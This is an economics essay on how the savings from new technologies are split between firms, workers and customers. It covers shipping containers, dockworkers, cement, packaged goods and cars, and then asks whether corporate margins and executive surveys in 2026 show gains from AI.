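The shipping container cut the cost of moving goods much more than scanners cut the cost of running a shop, but the shipping lines that adopted it earned thin profits for most of the following decades. Most of the gain seems to have gone to the businesses that sent and received goods, and through them to shoppers. Dockworkers on the American West Coast also got a share, which their union negotiated in 1960.

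### Loading ships by hand

Before containers, dockworkers handled each item of general cargo separately, a method called *break-bulk* shipping. The *Warrior*, which sailed from Brooklyn to Germany in 1954, carried 194,582 bags, barrels, crates and cartons. Workers moved each one from a truck or train to a warehouse, then to the ship's hold, where they stowed it so it would not shift at sea. Workers in Bremerhaven did the same in reverse. The crossing took ten and a half days, but some cargo spent more than three months in transit. Loading and unloading made up more than a third of the voyage's cost, according to the economist Marc Levinson in *The Box That Shrank the World*.

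In April 1956 Malcom McLean, who owned a trucking company, sent 58 truck bodies from Newark to Houston on the deck of a converted tanker, the *Ideal X*. His accountants put the cost of loading the ship at 15.8 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for an average break-bulk ship. Those figures exclude the cost of the containers and the labour of packing them. The saving grew as the equipment improved. The first crane designed for containers, introduced in 1959, could move 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times as much as an average gang of dockworkers.

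Faster loading also made ships more productive. A break-bulk ship often spent two-thirds of its working time in port. If that share fell to a fifth, the same ship could make 2.4 times as many voyages. Larger ships then became worth building, because they no longer had to spend weeks at the dock.

*Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) collects figures from a 1972 McKinsey study of the first five years of container shipping in Britain and western Europe.

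| | 1965 | 1970–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of dock labour | 1.7 tons an hour | 30 tons an hour |
| European ports where ships loaded for Australia | 11 | 3 |
| Insurance, Australia–Europe trade | £0.24 a ton | £0.04 a ton |
| Cost of capital tied up in transit, Hamburg to Sydney | £2 a ton | £1 a ton |

Containers made insurance cheaper because a sealed box is harder to damage or steal from. They also cut the journey between Europe and Australia from 70 days to 34. The cargo was worth about £60 a ton, so at 15% interest, the shorter journey saved its owner about 89 pence a ton, over four times the saving on insurance.

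### How much shipping costs fell and trade grew

Shipping lines copied one another quickly once they had agreed on standard sizes. In the summer of 1965 they announced 26 ship conversion projects within a few weeks, and within three years of the first transatlantic container service in 1966, containerships carried almost all North Atlantic trade. The savings therefore soon spread across the industry, and competing firms usually have to pass shared savings on to customers.

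Nobody recorded the cost of shipping the same goods with and without containers during the years when containers were replacing the older method. Levinson's example in *The Box* is a thousand shirts going from Bangkok to Geneva. Economists have therefore had to infer the saving from its effects on trade.

Bernhofen and his co-authors used data on trade between 157 countries in about 500 product groups from 1962 to 1990. Because 122 of the countries began handling containers at different times between 1966 and 1983, they could compare trade between countries that both had container ports or rail terminals with trade between other pairs. Among 22 industrial countries, containers were associated with a 1,240% increase in trade in a typical product after 15 years. Containers can't have caused all of this increase, because world trade grew only about sevenfold after inflation between the early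 1960s and 1990, and countries whose trade was growing fast had more reason to build container ports. In the full sample, trade between countries that adopted containers was already growing faster before they did so.

Their other comparison is more convincing. In 1968 a society of German engineers classified products by whether they suited containers. Among industrial countries that had adopted containers, trade in suitable products rose by 17.4% relative to trade in unsuitable ones within five years. For all countries the figure was 14.1%, but the effect took 10 to 15 years to appear. Before adoption, the two groups of products had grown at similar rates. These estimates are probably too low, because new ports and rail links also helped products that do not fit in a container, and the comparison leaves out gains the two groups share.

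The growth in trade is also evidence that shipping lines and ports passed on some of the saving. If they had kept all of it, exporters would have paid as much as before for the same service and had no reason to ship more.

In *Shipping inside the Box*, Coşar and Demir (2018) estimated the saving from containers using Turkish customs records for 2013, which cover 27,241 exporters and show whether each shipment went in a container. They compared products that the same firm sold in the same sector and country, some in containers and some not, and inferred the difference in cost from the difference in sales. A container costs about 27% more than break-bulk at the start of the journey, but its cost rises more slowly with distance, so it becomes cheaper after 103 km. At 10,400 km, the median distance between countries, its variable cost is 16% to 22% lower. In American import records, freight and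 insurance per kilogram were also typically about 20% lower for goods in containers than for the same product sent from the same country as break-bulk.

Containers also typically have a 70% higher fixed cost than break-bulk, partly because a firm that can't fill one must pay someone to combine its goods with other firms' goods. About a third of Turkish exporters never used containers in 2013. Coşar and Demir calculate that without containers, seaborne exports would have been 14% lower for Turkey and 21% lower for the United States. They compare containers with break-bulk shipping in 2013, which firms still chose where it suited them, so the saving over 1950s methods was probably larger.

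### Why freight rates hardly fell

These savings are hard to find in published freight rates. Hummels (2007) found in *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization* that ocean shipping costs were not much lower, as a percentage of the value of the goods, than in the 1950s. Ocean rates even rose between 1974 and 1984, after the container had spread. In *Market Entry and Trade Weighted Import Costs*, Bridgman calls it puzzling that American freight costs fell so little from 1974 to 2006.

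Hummels's main explanation is that other costs rose at the same time. Fuel is one of a ship's largest expenses, and oil prices jumped twice in the 1970s. In his data, doubling the share of trade that went in containers cut shipping costs by 3% to 13%, but higher fuel prices offset the saving. Without containers, rates would have risen further.

Ports also had to pay for cranes and a great deal of land for container terminals, and they recover that money through charges that shipping lines build into their rates. Antwerp alone spent $4 billion on expansion between 1987 and 1997. Part of what the industry saved on dock labour therefore paid for machinery.

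Ocean rates also cover only one part of the journey. Bernhofen and colleagues cite a 1964 breakdown of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France. Port costs made up 48.7% of the total, ocean shipping 24.4%, and land transport the rest. If containers had halved the port costs and changed nothing else, the door-to-door cost would have fallen by 24%, but an index of ocean rates would have stayed the same.

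Freight rates also leave out the value of speed. Levinson (2006), in *Thinking Out of the Box*, cites an estimate that each day at sea adds 0.8% to an exporter's costs. At that rate, the 36 days that containers saved between Europe and Australia would have been worth 29% of the cargo's value, but the interest saving calculated above is only 1.5% of it. The difference represents costs such as spoilage, missed sales and the extra stock that firms hold in case a delivery is late. These matter far more for fashion than for wool, so the right figure for that route could be almost anywhere between 1.5% and 29%. Hummels suggested that the real gains "might come from quality changes in transportation services". Price indexes miss these changes, as many deflators do.

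The mix of goods changed too. Suppose shipping a shirt costs $5 before containers, and only $50 shirts are worth sending, so freight is 10% of the value of trade. Containers lower the cost to $3, and importers now buy two $20 shirts for every $50 one. Freight is then $9 on $90 of goods, still 10%, even though shipping each shirt costs 40% less.

### Why the shipping lines did not keep the gain

Regulators delayed the effect on prices by requiring rates to depend on a container's contents, although a railway or trucking company spent the same to carry a box of furniture as a box of cigarettes. Shipping lines might have kept more of the saving under such rules, but they first had to spend heavily on new ships and containers. They often had to buy cranes too, because ports such as New York and London hesitated to invest in an unproven technology. The cost ruined some of the oldest lines. McLean's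 company, Sea-Land, foundered after he sold it to R.J. Reynolds and eventually became part of the Danish carrier Maersk (Levinson 2006). McLean later bought United States Lines and ordered a fleet of giant ships for it, but the company went bankrupt in 1986.

Shipping lines are prone to price wars because most of the cost of a voyage does not depend on how much the ship carries. If a voyage costs $5 million for the ship, crew and fuel, plus $400 to handle each container, a line that carries 5,000 containers spends an average of $1,400 on each. But a line with empty space gains from any customer who pays more than $400, so when a route has too many ships, rates can fall far below $1,400. They can stay there for years because ships last for decades.

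Larger ships make the problem worse. Suppose a ship that holds 10,000 containers costs $7 million a voyage, plus $400 for each container it carries. A full ship costs $1,100 per container, so every line has a reason to order one. If they all do and trade does not double, the ships sail half empty at $1,800 per container. As with Buffett's textile mills, each line makes a sensible investment, but the industry ends up no richer. In the meantime, customers gain from the low rates.

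The industry's record fits this description. Bernhofen and colleagues quote the geographers Kuby and Reid, who wrote that after 1982 container shipping was mature and had "low margins and greatly improved services". South Korea's Hanjin, one of the largest carriers in the world, collapsed in 2016 after years of low freight rates. Bankruptcies and thin margins are only indirect evidence about returns on capital, but they would be surprising if the shipping lines had kept much of a saving this large.

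Cartels once limited price competition. The shipping lines on a route usually belonged to a *conference*, which set common rates, and governments exempted conferences from competition law. An American law of 1984 let members depart from the common rates, and another in 1998 let them sign confidential contracts with individual customers. The European Union ended its exemption in October 2008. Lines still share space on one another's ships, but they have lost their main legal way to keep rates up. Levinson writes that container shipping began to drive freight costs down in the two decades after the early 1980s. That timing would fit the weakening of the cartels, but Bridgman's American data show little of that fall.

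Carriers finally earned large profits in 2021 and 2022. During the pandemic, households bought more goods while port congestion delayed ships, and customers bid up the price of the remaining space. Maersk, which had roughly broken even in 2019, made $18.0 billion in 2021. In 2022 it made $29.3 billion, a net margin of 36%, although it carried fewer containers than the year before. Its profit fell to about $3.9 billion in 2023 as the congestion cleared and new ships arrived. The technology was the same throughout, so carriers' margins are a poor measure of what it achieved. They were low while containers were transforming trade and rose when shipping capacity was scarce.

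### The dockworkers' agreement of 1960

Like the surgeons in the earlier example, West Coast dockworkers controlled something that was hard to replace. The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union had won rules that limited the weight of each load and set the size of work gangs. In practice, half of an eight-man crew often played cards while the other half worked. In the late 1950s, the union's leaders decided that they could not hold off machinery forever and would do better to sell the shipping lines their consent to it.

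Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring unnecessary men. In return, they paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed a minimum weekly income to men who lost hours because of the new methods, but not to those who lost them because trade had declined. It also paid for early retirement. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

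Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that shippers and the industry saved about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. The dockworkers' $29 million was about a seventh of that, or $2,900 for each of the 10,000 full-time men on the coast. Much of the saving came from larger loads and smaller gangs, since containers did not enter international trade until 1966. The Vietnam War kept the ports busy, so the men did not need most of the income guarantee. In 1966 the fund still held $13 million, and the union voted to pay each man a $1,200 bonus.

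More than a third of the members had voted against the agreement. Younger men complained that heavier loads had brought back the old pace of work, and the writer Eric Hoffer, then a dockworker, objected that his generation had no right to sell conditions that earlier dockworkers had won. The agreement covered only fully registered men, so casual workers and anyone who might have joined the trade later got nothing. Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director during the negotiations, judged in 1979 that members had suffered only a temporary setback, according to Air Freight News.

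Dockworkers who kept their jobs did very well. Full-time registered dockworkers on the West Coast earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*, and their current contract included a one-time $70 million bonus for working during the pandemic. But far fewer people share these gains. New York and London each had more than 50,000 registered dockworkers in the early 1950s, and most of those jobs are gone.

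### Ports, importers and shoppers

Much of the trade that old ports lost went to new ones nearby. San Francisco's narrow piers had no room to store containers, and its business moved across the bay to Oakland, which had space and direct rail and road connections. London and Liverpool lost their dominance to Tilbury and Felixstowe. Ports competed for shipping lines by building terminals, often with public money, so even successful ports had to spend much of what they gained.

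The gain to importers is larger and harder to measure. Freight had made up 10% to 30% of the cost of imported goods before the container, so a 20% cut in freight would have made an import 2% to 6% cheaper. Importers also needed less stock once deliveries became reliable. Levinson calculates that American businesses outside farming held about $1 trillion less stock in 2004 than if they had kept the 1980s ratio of stock to sales, which saved them $80 billion to $90 billion a year in interest. Computers also contributed to this saving, as they did to the gains in retailing. Walmart built its strategy around reliable deliveries, but its margins did not widen.

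Shoppers gained most from products that had not been worth shipping before. In the 1950s French women mostly wore clothes made in Paris and American women clothes made in New York, because only the best garments were worth the cost of shipping. Over the three decades to 2002, the number of different goods Americans imported quadrupled. Levinson cites an estimate that this extra variety was worth nearly 3% of the economy to consumers, or roughly $300 billion a year, which official statistics did not include. The container accounts for only part of that gain, because the estimate covers all new imports, including those that resulted from lower tariffs and China's opening to foreign investment. Some of the gain came at the expense of workers in American and European factories, which expensive shipping had protected from foreign competition.

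Places far from a busy port gained least. A study that Levinson cites found that sending a container from Baltimore to Durban, South Africa, cost $2,500, and hauling it the remaining 215 miles to Maseru, the capital of Lesotho, cost another $7,500.

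## When do firms keep the savings from a new technology?

American makers and sellers of packaged goods seem to have kept more of their savings than the shipping lines did. Between 2006 and 2019, their estimated costs fell by about 30% after inflation, while their prices rose slightly. Economists have studied several industries over decades in this way, with very different results. Cement makers adopted a cheaper technology that drove many plants out of business, but their markups barely rose. Carmakers' costs also fell, and car buyers received most of the gain.

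### Packaged goods and less price-sensitive shoppers

*Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences* (Döpper, MacKay and colleagues, 2024) uses prices and quantities from American retail chains to study 133 product categories, such as cereal, shampoo and cold medicine. It follows the demand approach, inferring marginal costs for each category and year from prices and customers' sensitivity to price.

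The average markup over marginal cost grew from about 45% of the price in 2006 to about 60% in 2019. After inflation, the price of a typical product that sold for $1.00 in 2006 rose to $1.02, while its marginal cost fell from 55 cents to about 39 cents. Markups rose on individual products, not because shoppers moved to brands with higher markups. Changes in market concentration explained almost none of the increase.

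Döpper and colleagues simulated the two main causes separately. Lower costs alone would have widened the gap between price and cost, as a share of the price, by about 13%. They attribute this to firms passing on only part of the saving, but the gap would have widened even if firms had passed on all of it. If the price of the $1.00 product had fallen by the full 16 cents, the gap would still have been 45 cents, or 54% of the new price, which is about 19% wider than before. The second cause matters more for who received the saving. Shoppers became less sensitive to price, which alone would have widened the gap by about 15% by raising prices. The two changes together account for about 85% of the actual rise. Falling costs lowered prices, but less sensitive shoppers let firms raise them again, so prices ended roughly where they started.

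Shoppers seem to have put less effort into finding low prices. They redeemed 2.6 billion coupons in 2006 and 1.3 billion in 2019, although companies were still issuing hundreds of billions a year in 2015. Adults aged 25 to 54 spent 21% less time shopping for consumer goods. Döpper and colleagues suggest that people had come to value their time more. Brand (2021), who also found that food shoppers had become less price-sensitive, argues that technology gave sellers more power over price, because better supply chains let stores stock more niche products that suit individual tastes.

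The main weakness is that the costs were inferred from a model, not observed. If customers become less likely to leave and the price does not rise, the model implies that the firm's costs fell, so an error in estimating price sensitivity would also produce an error in the cost estimates. Some outside evidence supports these estimates. Procter & Gamble expected a savings plan to cut its yearly costs by $3.6 billion in 2019, and the estimated cost of coffee moves one for one with world coffee prices.

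Consumer surplus from these products rose from $678 to $942 a person per year, and producer surplus from $264 to $369, so consumers received about 70% of the combined gain. That is not their share of the cost saving, because prices did not fall. The products did not seem better to shoppers either, so the increase in consumer surplus probably comes from shoppers caring less about price, which raises the dollar value the model puts on their purchases. A more useful comparison is with 2019 costs and shoppers but 2006 markups, which would have made consumer surplus $1,111, or 18% higher. The poorest quarter of households were no better off in 2019 than in 2006.

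### Cement kilns that closed their rivals

Cement makers heat limestone in long rotating kilns. A *precalciner* kiln uses exhaust gases and a second burner to heat the raw material before it enters the rotating section, so the kiln can be much shorter and is 25% to 35% more fuel-efficient. It can also produce far more. In *Technology and Market Power*, Miller, Osborne and colleagues (2023) studied the spread of precalciner kilns through the American cement industry from 1974 to 2019. Cement buyers negotiate confidential contracts, so they modelled each sale as an auction among suppliers and chose the model's parameters to match published totals for prices, production and consumption.

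The number of plants nearly halved, though the industry's capacity rose by 20%. For the typical buyer, competition fell from the equivalent of 4.6 equal-sized firms to 3.5. The markup rose only from about 1.19 to 1.24, and the inflation-adjusted price was about $102 a tonne in both years. To separate the causes, Miller and colleagues started with the 1974 market and introduced the changes one at a time.

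| Change | Effect on price per tonne | Effect on price minus marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, fuel prices and similar conditions | +$14.80 | −$0.16 |
| Plant closures | +$19.15 | +$0.59 |
| Modern kilns | −$28.00 | +$0.03 |
| New plants | −$6.57 | −$0.07 |
| Mergers | +$0.35 | +$0.50 |

With the number of plants held fixed, buyers got almost all the savings from the new kilns. But a modern kiln costs about $233 million, and a plant that bought one while producing only as much as a typical 1974 plant would have had an average cost above the price. Plants that bought one had to expand, so fewer plants were needed. Miller and colleagues therefore think the kilns caused most of the plant closures. If the kilns caused all of the closures, the kilns and closures together lowered the price by about $9 a tonne and widened the gap between price and marginal cost by about 60 cents.

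The closures raised prices mainly because the remaining plants ran closer to capacity, where each extra tonne costs more to make. The 60 cents therefore understates the owners' gain, since they also earned more on the tonnes that were cheaper to make, though they had to spend some of that money on the kilns.

Other evidence from cement also suggests that industry-wide savings go to buyers. Miller, Osborne and Sheu (2014), in *Pass-Through in a Concentrated Industry*, found that cement makers passed on industry-wide cost changes in full, however much competition they faced. When a cost change affected only one firm, that firm passed on just part of it, and less where competition was stronger. In a 2017 version of the paper, the three calculated that producers would bear only about 11% of the burden of carbon regulation. If the same holds for falling costs, producers would keep about 11% of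 an industry-wide saving.

Firms may also adopt a technology first in places where they can keep more of the savings. *Finding Mr. Schumpeter* (Macher, Miller and Osborne, 2021) found that cement plants were more likely to buy a new type of kiln when they had few competitors nearby. If so, early adopters' profits could overstate what later adopters will earn.

Markups in steel fell between 1963 and 2002 because new technology reduced fixed costs, according to Network Law Review's *Rising Market Power*. Minimills, which are much smaller than traditional steelworks, made it cheaper to enter the industry. In wholesaling, the larger firms invested heavily in information technology and international reach. Their markups rose between 1992 and 2012, but real prices fell and retailers had more products to choose from.

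### Cars, where buyers received most of the gain

*The Evolution of Market Power in the US Automobile Industry* (Grieco, Murry and Yurukoglu, 2023) uses the sales, prices and features of nearly every car model sold in America from 1980 to 2018. It also uses surveys in which buyers named the car they would have bought instead, which show how closely models compete. Over the period, the median gap between price and marginal cost fell from 32.5% of the price to 18.5%. Consumers' share of the total available surplus rose from 62% to 82%, and the average household's consumer surplus rose by about $8,000.

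The cost of building a car with given features fell by 1.4% a year, or roughly 40% over the whole period. Real prices still rose because cars became larger, more powerful, safer and more reliable, so the saving was not visible in sticker prices. These improvements also made cars more expensive to build, and carmakers could not pass all of the extra cost on to buyers, which is a large part of why their markups fell.

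Grieco and colleagues tested the role of competition by simulating the car market under different ownership. If General Motors, Ford and Chrysler had owned all the foreign brands, consumers would still have gained a great deal. Only a cartel of all carmakers would have taken away much of the gain. The six largest companies would have had to fix prices together by 2018 to keep average markups at their 1980 level. A few companies were enough to pass most of the benefit to buyers, as long as they competed.

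The $8,000 figure depends on how one measures surplus. Grieco and colleagues compare each year's cars with the average value of not buying a new car over all 39 years. The more common method uses the value of not buying in that same year, and by that method consumer surplus hardly grew. The finding that consumers' share rose is safer because it holds under both methods.

The study also gives a reason not to treat markups as a measure of who gains. If a monopolist improves its product at no extra cost, it will raise its price and its markup, but in a standard model its customers are still better off.

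### When sales move to high-margin firms

An industry's margin can rise even if no firm's margin does, because customers can move to firms with higher margins. Suppose two insurers each sell 500,000 policies a year at $100. A policy costs firm A $80 to provide and firm B $95, so their margins are 20% and 5%, and the industry's is 12.5%. Comparison websites then lead customers to move to firm A, perhaps because it settles claims faster. The table includes a second version in which the competition also forces both firms to cut their price to $98.

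| | Firm A's margin | Firm B's margin | Firm A's share of policies | Industry profit | Industry margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 5% | 50% | $12.5 million | 12.5% |
| Customers move, price stays at $100 | 20% | 5% | 80% | $17.0 million | 17.0% |
| Customers move, price falls to $98 | 18.4% | 3.1% | 90% | $16.5 million | 16.8% |

In the last row both firms' margins are lower and customers save $2 million a year, but the industry's margin is more than four percentage points higher. An economist who saw only the industry total would probably conclude that insurers had gained power over their customers.

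In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues argue that sales across much of the American economy have shifted to *superstar firms*, the most productive firms in an industry, which tend to have high markups and spend a small share of their revenue on wages. Sales move to these firms when globalisation or online price comparison makes customers more responsive to price. Technology with a large fixed cost can have the same effect, since a big firm spreads that cost over more sales. They give Walmart's stock-control systems as an example.

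"The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms" uses census records from 1982 to 2012 to test whether payroll falls as a share of sales because sales move to firms with lower payroll shares. In retail, the payroll share fell by 0.85 percentage points. It rose by 4.4 points at the typical surviving retailer, but the movement of sales towards retailers with low payroll shares lowered the total by 5.4 points. Shops that opened and closed account for the rest. In manufacturing, the payroll share fell by 6.7 points, of which 4.5 came from sales moving between surviving firms and 1.7 from changes at the typical firm. The movement of sales towards firms with low payroll shares was largest in the industries where the leading firms gained the most market share, and those industries also had faster productivity growth.

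Autor and colleagues also estimated markups in manufacturing. By one method, the average markup, weighted by firm size, rose from about 1.2 to 1.8, while the median stayed flat or fell in some versions. These figures have all the problems of estimating markups from firms' inputs. The payroll figures are more reliable because they don't require such an estimate, though a firm can also have a small payroll because it outsources more of its work.

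Whether the shift is good for customers depends on why it happened. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, think the changes in several industries probably reflect competition. Packaged goods don't fit the pattern, because markups on individual products rose.

Reallocation also makes Slok's evidence harder to interpret. If large companies use AI to take customers from small unlisted ones while their margins stay the same, the S&P 493's total profit grows but its overall margin does not change. If sales instead shift within the S&P 493 towards the companies with the highest margins, the overall margin rises even if AI has not changed any company's costs.

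### Which conditions hold for companies using AI?

Firms keep more of a saving if they have few rivals, if rivals cannot copy the technology, if size or data gives them an advantage, or if their customers pay little attention to price. Most companies that use AI cannot keep rivals from copying it, because competitors can rent the same models. The other three conditions vary by industry.

 

According to *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2026), how well a company's staff and procedures use the tools remains hard to copy. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) describes a similar problem with custom software, which no longer sets a firm apart once AI makes it cheap enough for every firm to have. Experience in checking and managing the AI's output takes longer to acquire, so it gives a firm a head start, but rivals can catch up, as they did with the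 loom and the barcode scanner.

Profit data are consistent with the idea of a head start but don't prove it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that, outside the technology sector, companies in the early stages of adoption had net margins 2 to 3 percentage points lower than companies with little or no AI, while those in the most advanced stage had margins 12.6 points higher. AI is unlikely to have caused all of that 12.6-point difference, because that would require a company to save more than 12% of its revenue and pass none of it on. Companies that were already very profitable, or that expected to benefit most, may have gone further with AI, as the paper also suggests.

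The number of rivals may depend on whether AI lowers the fixed costs of competing, as minimills did in steel, or raises them, as new kilns did in cement. Renting a model requires no factory, and if AI also makes software and accounting cheaper, it lowers the fixed costs of starting a business. That should bring in new competitors. But reorganising a company around AI is a fixed cost, which favours large firms. A $10 million project costs 0.1% of a year's revenue at a company with $10 billion of sales and 10% at one with $100 million.

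Data could favour established companies too. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that adopters with plenty of data keep improving their models while latecomers start with nothing, so the gap grows. This is plausible for an insurer that prices risks using decades of its own claims, but less so for a firm that uses a vendor's model to write emails or code, since the vendor has already trained it.

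Customers' attention to price is probably the condition that differs most between industries. Corporate buyers can ask several suppliers for bids and will expect a discount if they know that AI now does much of the work. Households that rarely compare banks or insurers put less pressure on prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes a related pattern in open-source software. When one layer of a product became free, the companies that controlled distribution or the customer relationship generally kept the profit. AI could weaken this advantage if it also makes prices easier to compare.

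AI can leave a firm with customers who are less sensitive to price on average. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models an expensive law firm that competes with a cheaper one. When the expensive firm does not use AI, its most profitable hourly rate exceeds its marginal cost by 1 divided by its clients' average price sensitivity, the share of work it loses for each extra dollar. Suppose half its work is routine and shrinks by 3% for each extra dollar, while the other half is sensitive litigation and shrinks by 1%. The average is 2%, so the firm charges $50 an hour above its cost. If the cheaper firm uses AI to win routine work until only a fifth of the expensive firm's hours are routine, the average falls to 1.4% and the expensive firm charges about $71 above its cost. It raises its rate even though AI has saved it nothing, while the clients who left pay less.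 If the expensive firm adopts AI too, its costs on routine work fall and its price could move either way.

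## What do margins, prices and surveys show about firms using AI in 2026?

Rogelberg reports that, according to Slok, the margin of the seven largest technology companies rose from about 15% to 25% between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, while the S&P 493's stayed flat at about 10%. By October, the seven were approaching 30% and the other companies were still close to 10%, according to Radar Digital's *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies* (2026).

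Apollo sells private loans and stakes in private companies, which compete for investors' money with the technology shares Slok warns about. But his figures come from Bloomberg, so other analysts can check them.

### The case that AI is weak

In August, Slok broke the S&P 493 down by sector. Health care margins had halved since 2015. Margins had stayed near 6% for consumer staples, such as food and soap, and near 8% for consumer discretionary companies, which sell things like cars and clothes. Energy and materials margins had lost most of their 2022 and 2023 gains, and real estate margins had not changed. Margins had risen in a few sectors, but he thought only by as much as they usually do when the economy recovers.

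Stock analysts did not expect much from AI outside the technology sector either. Apollo's *No Impact of AI Expected for Corporate Earnings Outside Tech* tracks their earnings forecasts from April 2025, when the United States announced large tariffs. The forecasts rose significantly for the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies but hardly changed for the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Apollo's *Still Waiting for AI to Trickle Down* (2026) shows revenue per employee falling at small companies, although Slok attributes some of their trouble to high interest rates.

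There is little sign that AI has produced large savings that competition has already passed on to customers. While few firms use a technology well, those firms should earn unusually high profits, as the first adopter did in the example with four firms. If AI were saving its early users a lot of money, some group of companies outside technology should have had rising margins for a few years. Slok found no such rise beyond what the business cycle could explain. The high margins of the most advanced adopters, described earlier, may predate AI. If AI had already spread so widely that competition had removed the extra profits, executives would presumably say that they use it heavily, but in the largest survey they said they did not.

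A weaker step in Slok's argument is the claim in *AI* (Slok, 2026), a note published in June, that the value of AI companies depends entirely on margins at the S&P 493 eventually rising. Companies could go on paying for AI for years without earning more from it, as the textile mills did with their looms. In February, Slok pointed out that fierce competition between model builders has made AI tools cheap and easy to get, whereas an innovator in computing in the 1980s could charge high prices until others built something similar (Rogelberg (2026), in *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment*). If every company can get the tools, rivals can copy each other's savings.

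### How flat the margins really were

"Near 10%" is a rough figure that could conceal a change of a point. Rogelberg also reports that the Bloomberg 500, an index of much the same companies as the S&P 500, had a steady margin of 12% over the same three years, which doesn't quite fit the other figures. If the seven technology companies had an eighth of the index's sales, the rise in their margins alone would have lifted the index's margin by 1.25 points. For the index to stay at 12%, the other companies' margins would have had to fall from about 11.6% to 10.1%. Either the S&P 493 did slightly worse than Slok's summary suggests, or some of the figures were rounded loosely. An error of about a point matters because Nordhaus's formula predicts a rise of only 0.4 points from a doubling of productivity growth.

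The average also combines sectors whose margins moved for unrelated reasons. Suppose energy and materials companies make a tenth of the S&P 493's sales, and their margin fell from 14% to 8% as commodity prices came down. This would lower the average by 0.6 points, so margins elsewhere would have to rise by almost 0.7 points to keep it flat. Slok reports some improvements and attributes them to the recovery. He may be right, but a chart of margins cannot show whether a half-point gain came from the recovery or from AI.

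The split between seven companies and 493 also separates AI sellers from adopters imperfectly. The 493 include chip and server makers that have earned a great deal from the boom, and the average stayed flat even so, which strengthens Slok's case. The seven include Apple and Tesla, which mostly use AI in their own products. Several of the seven were laying off staff in early 2023 after a weak year, so part of their rise was probably a recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech is cashing in on AI* reports that the seven have been widening their lead in revenue per employee since 2019, years before most companies had heard of generative AI.

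### Record profits in the national accounts

The national accounts seem to contradict Slok. American corporations' pre-tax profits reached an annual rate of $4.83 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, up 22.8% from a year earlier, according to GSFM's *Corporate Profits Before Taxes As A Share Of Nominal GDP* (2026), a fund manager's note. That was 14.9% of GDP, the highest share since the series began in 1947. If nominal GDP grew by about 6% over the year, the share was about 12.9% a year earlier.

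The 14.9% is a share of GDP, although it is often called a margin. A margin is a share of sales, and total sales are much larger than GDP. If a supplier earns $10 on a part it sells for $100, and a manufacturer earns $15 on a $150 product containing that part, each has a 10% margin. GDP counts only the final $150, because that price already includes the part, so the two profits together are 16.7% of GDP. If a company splits into two that trade with each other, their combined profits fall as a share of total sales but not as a share of GDP.

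The two measures also cover different companies and different income. The national figure includes millions of unlisted firms and is before tax, while the margins in Slok's charts are after tax. Differences of this kind probably also explain why EconoTimes gave a lower figure, 13.4%, for the third quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Corporate Profits* (2026) defines the national figure as what corporations earn "from current production", which excludes gains on investments. JPMorgan's profit of more than $21 billion in the second quarter, for instance, included a gain of several billion dollars on its stake in Visa, which raised the bank's margin but not the national total.

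The national profit figure includes the seven technology companies. GSFM suspected that they and other AI suppliers drove the growth, though the industry breakdown was not yet out. So profits could reach a record share of GDP while margins at most companies did not change.

Workers' share of output fell as profits rose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits, at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947. For the second quarter, GDN Online reported a fall from 53.7% to 52.9%, and Roytburg gave 52.8% after a revision. The bureau must have later revised the second-quarter figure upward, since it called 53.0% the record low. The differences between these figures are small, but they are as large as the effects that people look for in such data.

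Daco's view that the gains behind these numbers largely predate AI is well supported. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, investment, and slower hiring after companies overhired in the pandemic. The labour share has also been falling for decades, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and factories moving abroad among the causes. The labour share's fall of 0.8 points in one quarter is too fast for AI to have caused. Pay rose 2.6%, but oil prices had pushed up inflation so much that Daco described real pay as flat or slightly down. When prices rise faster than wages, the labour share falls even if technology doesn't change.

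The figures are evidence against the idea that workers have been receiving AI's gains as higher wages. They are consistent with firms replacing staff with AI services that cost about as much, which would move money from wages to the AI sellers' profits. But the fees would have to be large to change the national total, and they were still trivial in mid-2026 at JPMorgan, one of the heaviest users.

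### How little firms said they used AI

The best evidence that AI has had little effect on firms comes from a survey rather than from data on margins. Ivan Yotzov and his co-authors surveyed about 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and other executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Rogelberg reports that about two-thirds of the executives used AI, but only for about 1.5 hours a week, and that a quarter did not use it at work at all. Nearly 90% of firms said that AI had not affected their employment or productivity in the previous three years.

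Such light use cannot save much. If an executive does in 1.5 hours with AI what used to take 2.5 hours, a generous assumption, the saving is one hour, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week. If the whole staff saved as much, and pay made up 30% of the firm's sales, the saving would be worth 0.75% of sales before paying for the AI. A firm that kept all of it would raise its margin from 10% to 10.75%.

The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, forecasting that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. Under the same assumption about pay, a 1.4% gain in labour productivity saves about 0.4% of sales. If these executives are right, Slok's chart will still look flat in 2029, even if their firms pass none of the savings on to customers.

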